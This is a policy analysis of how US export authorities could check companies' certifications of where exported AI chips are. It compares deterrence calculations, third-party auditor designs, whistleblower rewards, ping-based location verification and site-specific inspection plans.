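Suppose a company can gain $5 million by diverting chips through a $10 million sale, and the penalty is twice the value of the sale, or $20 million. Diversion is unprofitable on average if the chance that the company is caught and pays is more than 25 percent, because the expected penalty is then more than $5 million.

More generally, the probability has to exceed the gain divided by the loss. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

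| Situation | Loss if caught | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of twice the sale; the company keeps the gain | $20 million | 25% |
| The same fine, and a court also takes the gain | $25 million | 20% |
| Only half of the detected cases end in the fine | $10 million on average | 50% |
| Fine of half the sale, the rate Bosch paid | $5 million | 100% |
| Only the fixed fine of $374,474 | $0.4 million | Not achievable |
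| A shell company with $2 million left to seize | $2 million | Not achievable |
| The $20 million fine, plus $480 million of business lost to an export ban | $500 million | 1% |

*All figures except the fixed fine are illustrative. Where the needed probability is "not achievable", diversion pays even if detection is certain.*

The last two rows quantify the earlier argument for trusting a large American cloud company more than a shell company. Even a 1 percent chance of an export ban might deter the cloud company.

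However, BIS has to be willing to use the ban. Cutting off a major cloud provider would also hurt its customers, which may include government agencies, and the provider knows this. A smaller penalty that BIS would impose may deter the provider more. BIS can issue narrower denial orders, such as one covering a single subsidiary. Commerce could also take away the company's right to certify and require it to pay for on-site inventories.

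The threat of prison can deter a site manager who could make $500,000 from stolen servers and wouldn't have to pay the company's fine. If the manager considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $5 million, a 10 percent chance of prison is enough to make the theft not worth the risk. But the threat works only if American or local prosecutors can have the manager arrested. One of the three defendants in the Supermicro case had still not appeared in court seven months after the indictment.

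The needed probability covers every step from the first suspicion to the payment of the fine. Under the weighted lottery described earlier, a site that BIS considered safe had an 11 percent chance of a visit each year. If each visit has a 95 percent chance of revealing the loss, the chance of detection is about 10 percent in one year and 28 percent over three years. The three-year figure is just above the 25 percent needed in the first example, but it is enough only if the company can't replace the missing chips in the meantime and BIS acts on every bad result. BIS has often been slow to act. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026), by a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, argues that critical audits like those of 2026 often lead agencies to tighten enforcement.

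Epoch guesses that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected, which is also close to the 25 percent in the example. This is not very reassuring, because many of the smugglers Epoch counts as detected have paid nothing.

Smugglers don't know these probabilities, and some will smuggle even when they should expect to lose money. The calculation still shows Commerce which number to work on. Doubling a fine that a shell company can't pay won't deter it, whereas a deposit that the company forfeits for a false certification would put money at risk.

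### What an outside accountant's report establishes

Commerce could ask for an independent accountant's report with each certification. The Applied Materials settlement is a recent precedent. It requires the company to audit its export compliance program several times and make annual certifications to BIS in connection with those audits.

Accountants offer several kinds of report, and some establish much less than others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which sets the US professional standards for this work, distinguishes the following three.

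| Type of work | What the accountant does | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Tests records and controls, and gathers evidence from outside the company | An opinion on whether the company's statement is correct in all material respects ("reasonable assurance") |
| Review | Mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit | A conclusion that the accountant found no need for material changes ("limited assurance") |
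| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out specific steps agreed in advance | The findings from each step, with no opinion or conclusion |

In a review of the Malaysian data center, an accountant might ask why repairs had doubled and accept a sensible answer. In an examination, the accountant would be expected to ask the repair center for its own records, which is how the inspector found that 12 "repaired" chips had never arrived there.

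Agreed-upon procedures could be useful because Commerce could write the steps itself, such as "draw 335 serial numbers at random from the dated ledger and run device attestation on those chips with the network cables unplugged". The accountant would report how many chips passed and leave the judgment to Commerce. But the accountant would not look for anything outside those steps, such as a second warehouse.

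Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, and the accounting profession doesn't attach a percentage to it. Accountants test samples, and forged documents or collusion between employees can deceive even a competent accountant. NYU's article advises auditors to ask who supplied each document and what pressure that person was under.

The word "material" could also let shortages go unreported. An accountant used to checking inventories for financial statements might reasonably ignore a shortage of less than 1 percent, which at the Malaysian site would cover all 90 unexplained chips. If Commerce accepts accountants' reports, it should set the threshold as a number of chips rather than leave it to the accountant's judgment of what matters to investors.

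### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

These reports are of little use if the auditor wants to please the client. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution control in India.

The state of Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 factories to it.

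In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory. Independent technical staff repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements soon afterward at the same places. Economists call these repeat measurements back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were close to the back-checks.

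Most violations went unreported under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement. Average pollution from factories under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The regulator later adopted random assignment in its own rules.

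The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Commerce would take a risk by copying only the cheapest one.

#### How far the result carries over

A data center that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory that does. Back-checks should work even better for chips than for pollution, because pollution levels can change from one day to the next. If an auditor reports seeing 335 particular chips on Tuesday, a second inspector can ask to see 30 of them on Wednesday. If several are missing and nobody has recorded a removal, either the chips moved overnight or the auditor didn't see them.

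The experiment made auditors more willing to tell the truth, but it did not test whether they could spot a skilled deception. A dummy server can still fool an honest auditor. Smugglers can also avoid honest auditors by buying through a company that has none, whereas a factory can't move its smokestack to another country.

The regulator in Gujarat could enter factories and order them to close, but BIS has neither power in Malaysia. The market also differs, because a handful of cloud companies own a large share of the world's AI chips, and an audit firm may earn far more from other work for one of them than from the audit. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't remove that conflict of interest unless Commerce also barred them from auditing companies that buy their other services.

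The same four researchers also tested whether the regulator should simply inspect more often. They doubled the inspection rate at some of the factories, choosing the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly. In their 2018 paper, they suggest that the regulator had been better at finding extreme violators when it chose its own targets than random selection was. This supports giving suspicious data centers a higher chance of being picked in the inspection lottery.

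### Accredited export auditors

Grunewald and Onni Aarne propose a system of private auditors for controlled exports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, published by IAPS. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their inspection plans, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one. BIS could make this a license condition, or waive the license requirement for importers who hire an approved auditor.

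Accounting firms, companies that already inspect and certify goods, chip manufacturers, and new firms could apply to become auditors. They would compete on price while meeting BIS's standards. Random on-site inspections would be the basic method, but auditors could develop cheaper ones. BIS's January rule (Federal Register, 2026) set a precedent for compulsory private checks by requiring laboratory tests for chip sales to China.

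Grunewald and Aarne estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005 percent of the purchase price. They estimate that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the program and six to 14 people to run it, but describe these staffing figures as highly uncertain.

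The cost estimate works out to about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for the kind of visit described earlier. Sending two officers to a site for a week would cost $10,700 by the earlier estimate, so the same 840 visits a year would cost about $9 million. That would still be less than 0.03 percent of the price of a million chips, so cost isn't a strong objection even if the estimate is several times too low.

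The detection estimate is more doubtful because it seems to assume that an auditor who visits the right site will usually notice the loss. That is reasonable if hundreds of servers are missing, but an auditor who counts the servers and opens a few would probably miss a single chip taken from inside one.

The proposal's main weakness is that importers would hire the auditors. The same arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat, and price competition could make the problem worse, because the cheapest audit is often the least thorough. Accreditation helps, since an auditor caught lying could lose all its clients. But the penalties Grunewald and Aarne describe are for auditors who fail to carry out their approved plan, so an auditor who followed a weak plan exactly and missed a theft might face none.

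Commerce could keep the accredited auditors and adopt Gujarat's rules for paying, assigning and checking them. Importers would pay a fixed fee into a central fund, and BIS would assign auditors at random and have its own officers repeat perhaps one visit in 20. That would mean 42 repeat visits a year for a million chips. BIS might need new legal authority to collect the fees, although an independent organization could hold the money instead.

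The U.S. Code lets BIS fine the importer, but BIS would also have to open a case based on what the auditors found.

### Rewards for people who know

Stealing a few hundred servers takes a lot of people to unplug them, load the truck, change the records and possibly stick labels on replicas. If ten people know about a diversion and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. That is more than the 25 percent needed in the first deterrence example, even with no inspections. The figures are invented, and in practice the ten may all be loyal to the same boss, but tips can clearly make lying considerably riskier.

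In 2025, CNAS recommended paying for such tips. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would set up a reward program at the Commerce Department. A person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, or $2 million to $6 million on a $20 million fine.

Foreign citizens could qualify for an award, which matters because most people who see a diversion will be working abroad. Whistleblowers could report anonymously through a lawyer, though Commerce could require their names before paying. To receive an award, they would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days.

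An employer that retaliated might have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages. The bill doesn't make clear whether a technician in Malaysia could use that protection, and a Malaysian employer might ignore an American court.

The bill also generally excludes from awards people who learned of the violation through work in compliance or internal audit, who are the most likely to know that a certification is false. They could still qualify if they reported the problem inside the company and then waited 120 days, or if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. Congress presumably wants them to fix problems rather than hold them back for an award. But 120 days is long enough for missing servers to reach China. The Chip Security Act's regulations could shorten the delay by requiring compliance staff to report serious discrepancies directly to BIS,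 but those staff might then lose the award because their reports would no longer be voluntary.

Rewards for tips also depend on the money collected, so a tip about an insolvent shell company could stop a large smuggling operation and still earn nothing. If Congress allowed it, Commerce could fix this by paying a modest fixed reward for tips that lead to recovered chips.

The bill has wide support but is not law. The Senate passed it unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* notes that the House bill as introduced would pay rewards only where the fine collected was more than $1 million. There was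 no record of a full House vote by 5 December. Eastland reported that lawmakers had agreed to put three chip measures in the defense bill, but this bill was not among them. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Some whistleblower rewards already exist. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf, and a Justice Department pilot program for corporate whistleblowers. The Act covers fraud involving government money, such as unpaid tariffs, so it would rarely apply to a false statement about where chips are.

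### A test for a certification

A BIS reviewer can use the questions below to judge a certification. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the certification provides almost no evidence, and BIS should send it back. A bad answer to any of the others is a reason to ask for more evidence or move the site up the inspection list.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could a specific fact prove it false? | It gives serial numbers, a date and a list of exceptions | "All chips are accounted for" |
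| Can someone outside the company check that fact? | BIS or an auditor can visit and compare other companies' records | The only records are the company's own |
| Has the signer ruled out willful ignorance? | The signer states that they read every site's discrepancies, and each site manager signs too | The signer relies on "information provided to me" |
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | BIS assigned one at random, a central fund paid, and someone repeats some of the checks | The company hired one that also sells it other services |
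| Would a liar lose more than they gained? | The chance of being caught and punished exceeds the gain divided by the loss | The company has few assets, or BIS rarely follows up |
| Can the people responsible be punished? | They are in a country that would prosecute or extradite them | They could leave with the money |
| Could an employee safely report a lie? | Staff and contractors know how to reach BIS directly | Every complaint goes through the site manager |

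## Choosing between inspections, certifications and location signals

If chips support ping-based location verification, Commerce can check a certification without sending anyone abroad. This method estimates a chip's location by timing signals between the chip and trusted servers. It can check many chips cheaply, but only while they are switched on and connected to a network. The right method therefore depends on the kind of site, and many sites need more than one.

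### How ping-based verification works

The method uses the same keys as device attestation and adds a clock. Avellar describes the preparation, which falls mainly to chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD. A full check takes six steps:

1. The designer issues a software update that lets each chip answer location requests using a secret key stored in its hardware.
2. The designer sets up "landmark" servers at known addresses near major data centers.
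3. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
5. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
6. Whoever runs the system converts the delay into a maximum distance and compares the result with the chip ledger.

The conversion relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 4 milliseconds after sending the request. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip can be at most this far away:

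300 km per millisecond × 4 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 600 km

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. Cambodia, which Katten lists among the countries under an American arms embargo, is roughly 1,000 kilometers away, so the chip isn't there either. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometers of Singapore.

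A circle with a radius of 600 kilometers around Singapore covers most of peninsular Malaysia, part of Indonesia and the southern tip of Thailand. The ping shows that the chip is not in China, which may be all the Chip Security Act requires, but it does not show that the chip is at the address on its license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the area by combining the delays from several servers, since the chip must be inside all of their circles. IAPS accepts that this method is much less precise than GPS but considers it precise enough for export controls.

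GPS itself is a poor alternative. Its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers from Singapore, a range that includes southern China. It could also be nearby but on a congested network, or slow to produce the signature. A smuggler can easily add delay to obscure a chip's location, but can't make a signal travel from Hainan to Singapore and back in 4 milliseconds.

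A verifier that assumes typical internet speeds to get a more precise location can be fooled into placing a chip too close. Suppose it assumes that signals cover 100 kilometers per millisecond, because ordinary traffic takes indirect routes. A chip in Hainan with a direct fiber line to Singapore could reply in about 20 milliseconds, and the verifier would place it 1,000 kilometers away instead of 2,000. Avellar warns that smugglers could use private fiber in this way. The verifier should use the speed of light to rule places out and treat any more precise estimate as a lead to investigate.

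### Chips that do not reply

A chip in transit or storage can't respond to a ping, so the system can't detect a theft in transit until the chips are due to start operating. Even then, it probably won't show that a smuggled chip is in Shanghai, because the smuggler will keep the chip off any network that a landmark can reach. The only sign will be that the chip doesn't respond.

Chips often send no location signal for legitimate reasons, though, because operators switch servers off for maintenance, keep spares, send chips for repair and lose network connections. Suppose exporters have a million chips abroad, smugglers have taken 500 of them, and all 500 are silent, along with 2 percent of the others on any given day. About 20,500 chips would be silent, and only one in 41 of those would be smuggled.

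The ledger makes the list of chips that aren't responding short enough to use. If it accounts for 95 percent of the roughly 20,000 chips that are silent for innocent reasons, about 1,000 of them remain on the list alongside the 500 smuggled chips, so one in three chips left on the list has been smuggled. Waiting a month before investigating also helps, because network faults rarely last that long. But smugglers will try to enter false explanations in the ledger, so BIS should sometimes check chips listed as "in repair" too.

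A reply can also be faked. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. That person could then put the key in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer every ping promptly while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. This is promising, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform across a million chips or against someone trying to imitate one.

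An attacker who controlled a landmark could make it report any delay, without needing any keys. For important sites, the verifier should compare the delays reported by landmarks run by different organizations.

### How CSET compared the methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares five families of methods, and Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner. The paper says a method should be verifiable (roughly, someone else can check the result), accurate (the result is right), secure (a smuggler can't easily fake it) and repeatable (the verifier can run it again).

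Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

| Method | Met all four criteria? | How a smuggler might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | Dummy servers, if nobody tests them |
| Mail-in inspection | No | Fly in the requested chip, or send a replica |
| Video inspection | No | Stage the scene or generate the video |
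| Inventory management tools | No | Enter false data |
| Geolocation by satellite (GPS) | No | Broadcast a false signal |
| Geolocation by network connections | No | Route traffic through another country |
| Geolocation by ping | Yes | Extract the key, or take over a landmark |

*The middle column gives CSET's verdicts. The last column gives examples and is not CSET's list of reasons.*

As the last column suggests, passing the test does not rule out cheating. Feldgoise himself says that ping-based verification has serious limitations. Avellar rates mail-in inspection as highly effective, but CSET judges it more strictly. CSET's judgment seems sounder, because an owner could quickly fly in a chip from abroad.

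CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. The Chip Security Act would offer a wider choice, because company certifications are not among the five families. The closest family is inventory management tools, and a certification based only on the company's own records would share their weakness. A certification based on pings or inspections could meet the criteria, but only because of those checks.

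### What makes pings cheaper

CSET compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

Other published estimates don't all favor pings so clearly. Avellar estimates that a landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the software. An older IAPS estimate was under $1 million in total for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the older estimate assumed "several dozen" landmarks. By comparison, Grunewald and Aarne expected random inspections to cost $2.5 million a year for every million chips, and a more cautious estimate of the same visits came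 to about $9 million.

| Chips abroad | Inspections, low estimate | Inspections, cautious estimate | Landmark network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $1.3 million | $4.5 million | $2.5–12.5 million |
| 1 million | $2.5 million | $9 million | $2.5–12.5 million |
| 5 million | $12.5 million | $45 million | $2.5–12.5 million |

*Cost per year, before travel for the cautious estimate. The table assumes that the network costs the same however many chips it checks.*

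On these figures, inspections could be cheaper for half a million chips, while pings would probably be cheaper for 5 million. In its simulation, CSET found no scenario that favored inspections, so it presumably assumed that visits cost more, or that pings cost less or work better, than in the figures here that most favor inspections.

The number of chips affects the ranking of the methods most, because each new data center requires more visits but few or no new landmarks. The cost of a visit comes next, and it will rise if smugglers' replicas become good enough that inspectors have to open more servers. The total amount of smuggling matters less, because if smugglers divert twice as many chips in the same way, both methods should find about twice as many.

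The comparison also depends on what counts as detection. A ping system might flag 500 chips for not responding, without showing that any had left the country. If BIS then has to visit 200 sites to find out, those visits add about $2.1 million in costs, not including travel. The system's advantage over inspections will also shrink if smugglers learn to extract keys, because it will miss chips that a good inspector would have found.

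Chips found per dollar is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out speed and the evidence collected. Pings can run every day, so they might reveal a loss within days rather than months. Inspectors can photograph a false label, question staff and copy shipping records that a prosecutor could use. For this reason, CSET still wants inspections as a supplement, especially for enforcement after a first warning. Feldgoise says location checks mainly help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

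### The objections from industry and security critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association has objected that tracking is untested and perhaps infeasible. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 Tech Policy Press article by a government-relations strategist, similarly argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated networks. The article adds that tracking would need vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries.

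The objection that location verification isn't feasible has become much less convincing. Avellar notes that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia then developed its own version. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, citing Reuters, describes it as optional software that uses the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip is in.

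Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, says Nvidia privately told him it could locate its chips, according to a report on the Greek site Techblog (Βλαχάκης, 2026). Foster's account of a private conversation would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's later decision to require tracking from some customers supports it. The account is harder to reconcile with the position of the industry association, since Nvidia is a member.

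A better objection is that software that communicates with outside servers gives attackers another target. Nvidia has also campaigned against "backdoors", hidden ways to get into a system. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. That overstates the text it quotes, which only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, so a chip designer could still choose to build one.

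A chip that can only sign a random number gives an attacker far fewer options than one that accepts commands. Avellar's design limits the connection between the location software and the rest of the chip. The Commerce Department could require this limit and pay outside researchers to look for flaws before the software is installed on a million chips.

Even a safe system may worry foreign buyers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raises the concern that controls built into American chips could help foreign competitors. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors. A buyer in Indonesia might share that suspicion and buy Huawei chips instead, but the same buyer may like on-site visits by American officials even less. The concern about trust is therefore a reason to offer a choice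 of methods, not to rule out pings.

CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, argues that pings can work for large numbers of chips because they use security features the chips already have. It also points out that companies, not the government, would have to prove where the chips are. That reduces the burden on BIS but doesn't remove it, because someone independent still has to investigate chips that don't respond.

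### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia announced the requirement on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's closed House hearing.

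Nvidia introduced the software in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data center processors. This shows that it works outside a laboratory, but its coverage is still limited, since one company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported 136,000 Nvidia chips.

Reports differ on which providers the requirement covers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, says it applies to all specialist AI clouds outside the United States. CBS News and Bloomberg say it applies to "some", so a provider should ask Nvidia whether it is covered.

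According to CafeF, each chip receives a digital certificate during manufacturing. The software collects data on the chip's power use, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay. It signs the data with that certificate and sends it to Nvidia's verification server. BIS can then compare the result with the address on the export license.

Transformer reports that delay-based checks don't expose the data a chip is processing. Data on power use could still show when a customer is running a large job, and a location check doesn't need it. Some operators will object to sharing power data with their supplier. Nvidia could ease the concern by letting them send only the signed reply and its timing.

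The system also relies on Nvidia, which runs the verification server, to check its own customers. If Congress passes the Act, Commerce should not treat Nvidia's servers as "trusted" without testing them. BIS could ask Nvidia for the raw delay measurements, run a few landmarks of its own and compare the results. BIS would also need a separate arrangement for AMD's chips.

Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips remain where they are authorized to be. These visits could cover chips that pings can't reach, as long as staff work from Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia is creating a chief compliance officer role that will report to both Huang and the board. Reporting to the board could matter if a salesperson tries to get a hold on shipments lifted.

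### What a chip's location does not show

Even a perfect location system would not show who is using a chip. In the Tech Policy Press article's example, a processor in Singapore would send the same ping whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

Renting chips through the cloud is also easier than smuggling them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. If enforcement makes smuggling harder, more of these companies will probably try to rent.

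The November 2026 rule limits a Chinese customer's rentals to about 760 H100s. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a customer could exceed that limit by renting 8 percent of the chips, even if every chip was in its rack and answering pings. The customer could also spread the work over several sites. Katten explains that the rule therefore adds up capacity across linked data centers, and that it also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies.

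To enforce the limit, an auditor needs the cloud provider's records. Avellar proposes audits of computing supplied, using this formula:

Computing supplied = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds in use × number of chips

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a customer uses 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed, the total is about 10^24 operations. The auditor can check the inputs against the provider's allocation logs and bills. The November limit applies to the capacity available to the customer, so 1,000 H100s exceed it even if the customer hardly uses them.

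These audits can miss a Chinese developer that rents through a front company in Singapore, or that rents 500 chips from each of three unrelated providers. Avellar suggests that providers share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Katten notes that under the November rule, a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data center won't provide information about its customers.

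Allocation logs and bills show how much computing a customer bought but not what it was for. The customer's stated business can provide a clue. For example, a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips is worth questioning. Avellar rates this kind of check as mostly ineffective, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the demand. Some dangerous projects may also need too little computing to stand out.

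Of the three main methods, only certification could cover how chips are used as well as where they are, because the company that signs it may also have the customer records. Commerce would have to ask for those records explicitly.

### Choosing a method for each site

The table assumes that the final law lets Commerce choose and combine methods, as the June 2026 amendment does.

| Site | Main method | What to add |
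|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped site | On-site inventory | Certification, if a U.S. company has secure control |
| U.S. cloud company's data center | Certification | Pings, and a few random visits |
| Foreign cloud provider | Pings | An inventory after delivery, visits to silent chips and audits of customers |
| Distributor's warehouse | On-site inventory | Seals, and a deadline for each chip's first ping |

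#### An air-gapped site

Landmark servers outside an air-gapped data center can't ping the chips inside, so the choice is between an inventory and a certification. CAIS Action Fund cites air-gapped data centers as a reason for the Act to allow on-site audits. An inspector who runs device attestation over a direct cable also gets better evidence than a ping would provide.

The main drawback of inspections is the time between visits, which several short, random visits a year would reduce. If an American company runs the site, it can also certify between visits that it still controls the chips. If a foreign operator won't admit inspectors, the Commerce Department should refuse the export license, because no other method could replace the visits.

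#### A U.S. cloud company's data center

Certification suits a company that owns the chips and runs the site itself, as long as it meets the demanding version of the control test.

Location pings can address the main weakness of certification, which is that headquarters may be relying on a dishonest site manager. The manager can mark a stolen server as "installed" in the ledger but can't make it respond from Malaysia once it is in China, unless someone has extracted its keys. The ping results should go directly to headquarters, and the company should send BIS a dated copy with each certification.

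The company could use its other data centers as landmarks to keep costs down. But someone else should own at least one landmark near each site, because otherwise the company would be vouching for both the location of its chips and the landmarks used to check it. Contracts with customers who rent whole servers should require them to leave the location software running.

BIS could then make only occasional random visits. It should visit sooner if many chips stop sending location signals or the company can't say who its largest customers are.

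#### A foreign cloud provider

The provider normally can't certify where its chips are, and the American seller can't do so on its behalf. Pings are the best way to monitor the chips' location continuously, but they need a reliable starting point. Soon after delivery, an independent inspector should inventory the chips, match their serial numbers to the seller's records, and confirm that every chip can respond to a landmark's pings.

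Inspectors can then use pings to decide where to look. Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips and 250 don't respond. The ledger lists 160 as spares and 50 as away for repair, which leaves 40 unexplained, or five servers' worth. An inspector can look for the 200 chips that should be in the building and ask the repair center about the other 50.

The inspector should also run a demanding computing job on 60 randomly chosen chips that did answer, with the network cables unplugged. An ordinary computer with a stolen key couldn't complete the job. If about 5 percent of the replies were false, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one. The whole check covers 310 chips, while without pings the inspector would have to check 582 chips at random for a 95 percent chance of noticing that 50 were missing.

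Avellar suggests a similar order, with pings as the first warning, video as a periodic check, and visits for high-risk exports or signs of trouble. A provider with a history of problems should get random visits even if all its chips respond to pings, and should let auditors examine its customer records.

#### A distributor's warehouse

Chips in a warehouse have no power and can't send location signals, so only an inventory can show that they are there. Several of the largest distributors are American, so one of them might be able to certify its own warehouse. But a distributor loses control of the chips when it sells them, which is when the risk of diversion rises.

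Documents can cover part of a chip's journey. Avellar proposes following a random sample of chips through invoices, carrier tracking records and the receiving site's reports. Because smugglers can forge all of these, the inspector should get the tracking records directly from the carrier.

The most useful addition would be a deadline for confirming each chip's location. When a chip leaves the warehouse, the seller could record its approved destination and require it to respond to a landmark server near that address within, say, 60 days. If 1,000 chips leave and 950 respond in time, someone has to find the other 50. If the buyer's chips are air-gapped, an inspector would need to visit by the same date instead.

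Such a deadline would have made the scheme alleged in the Supermicro case much harder to carry out. Non-working replicas can't respond to a ping, even if they carry the right stickers, so the company that ordered the servers would have had to explain why thousands of them had never been switched on.
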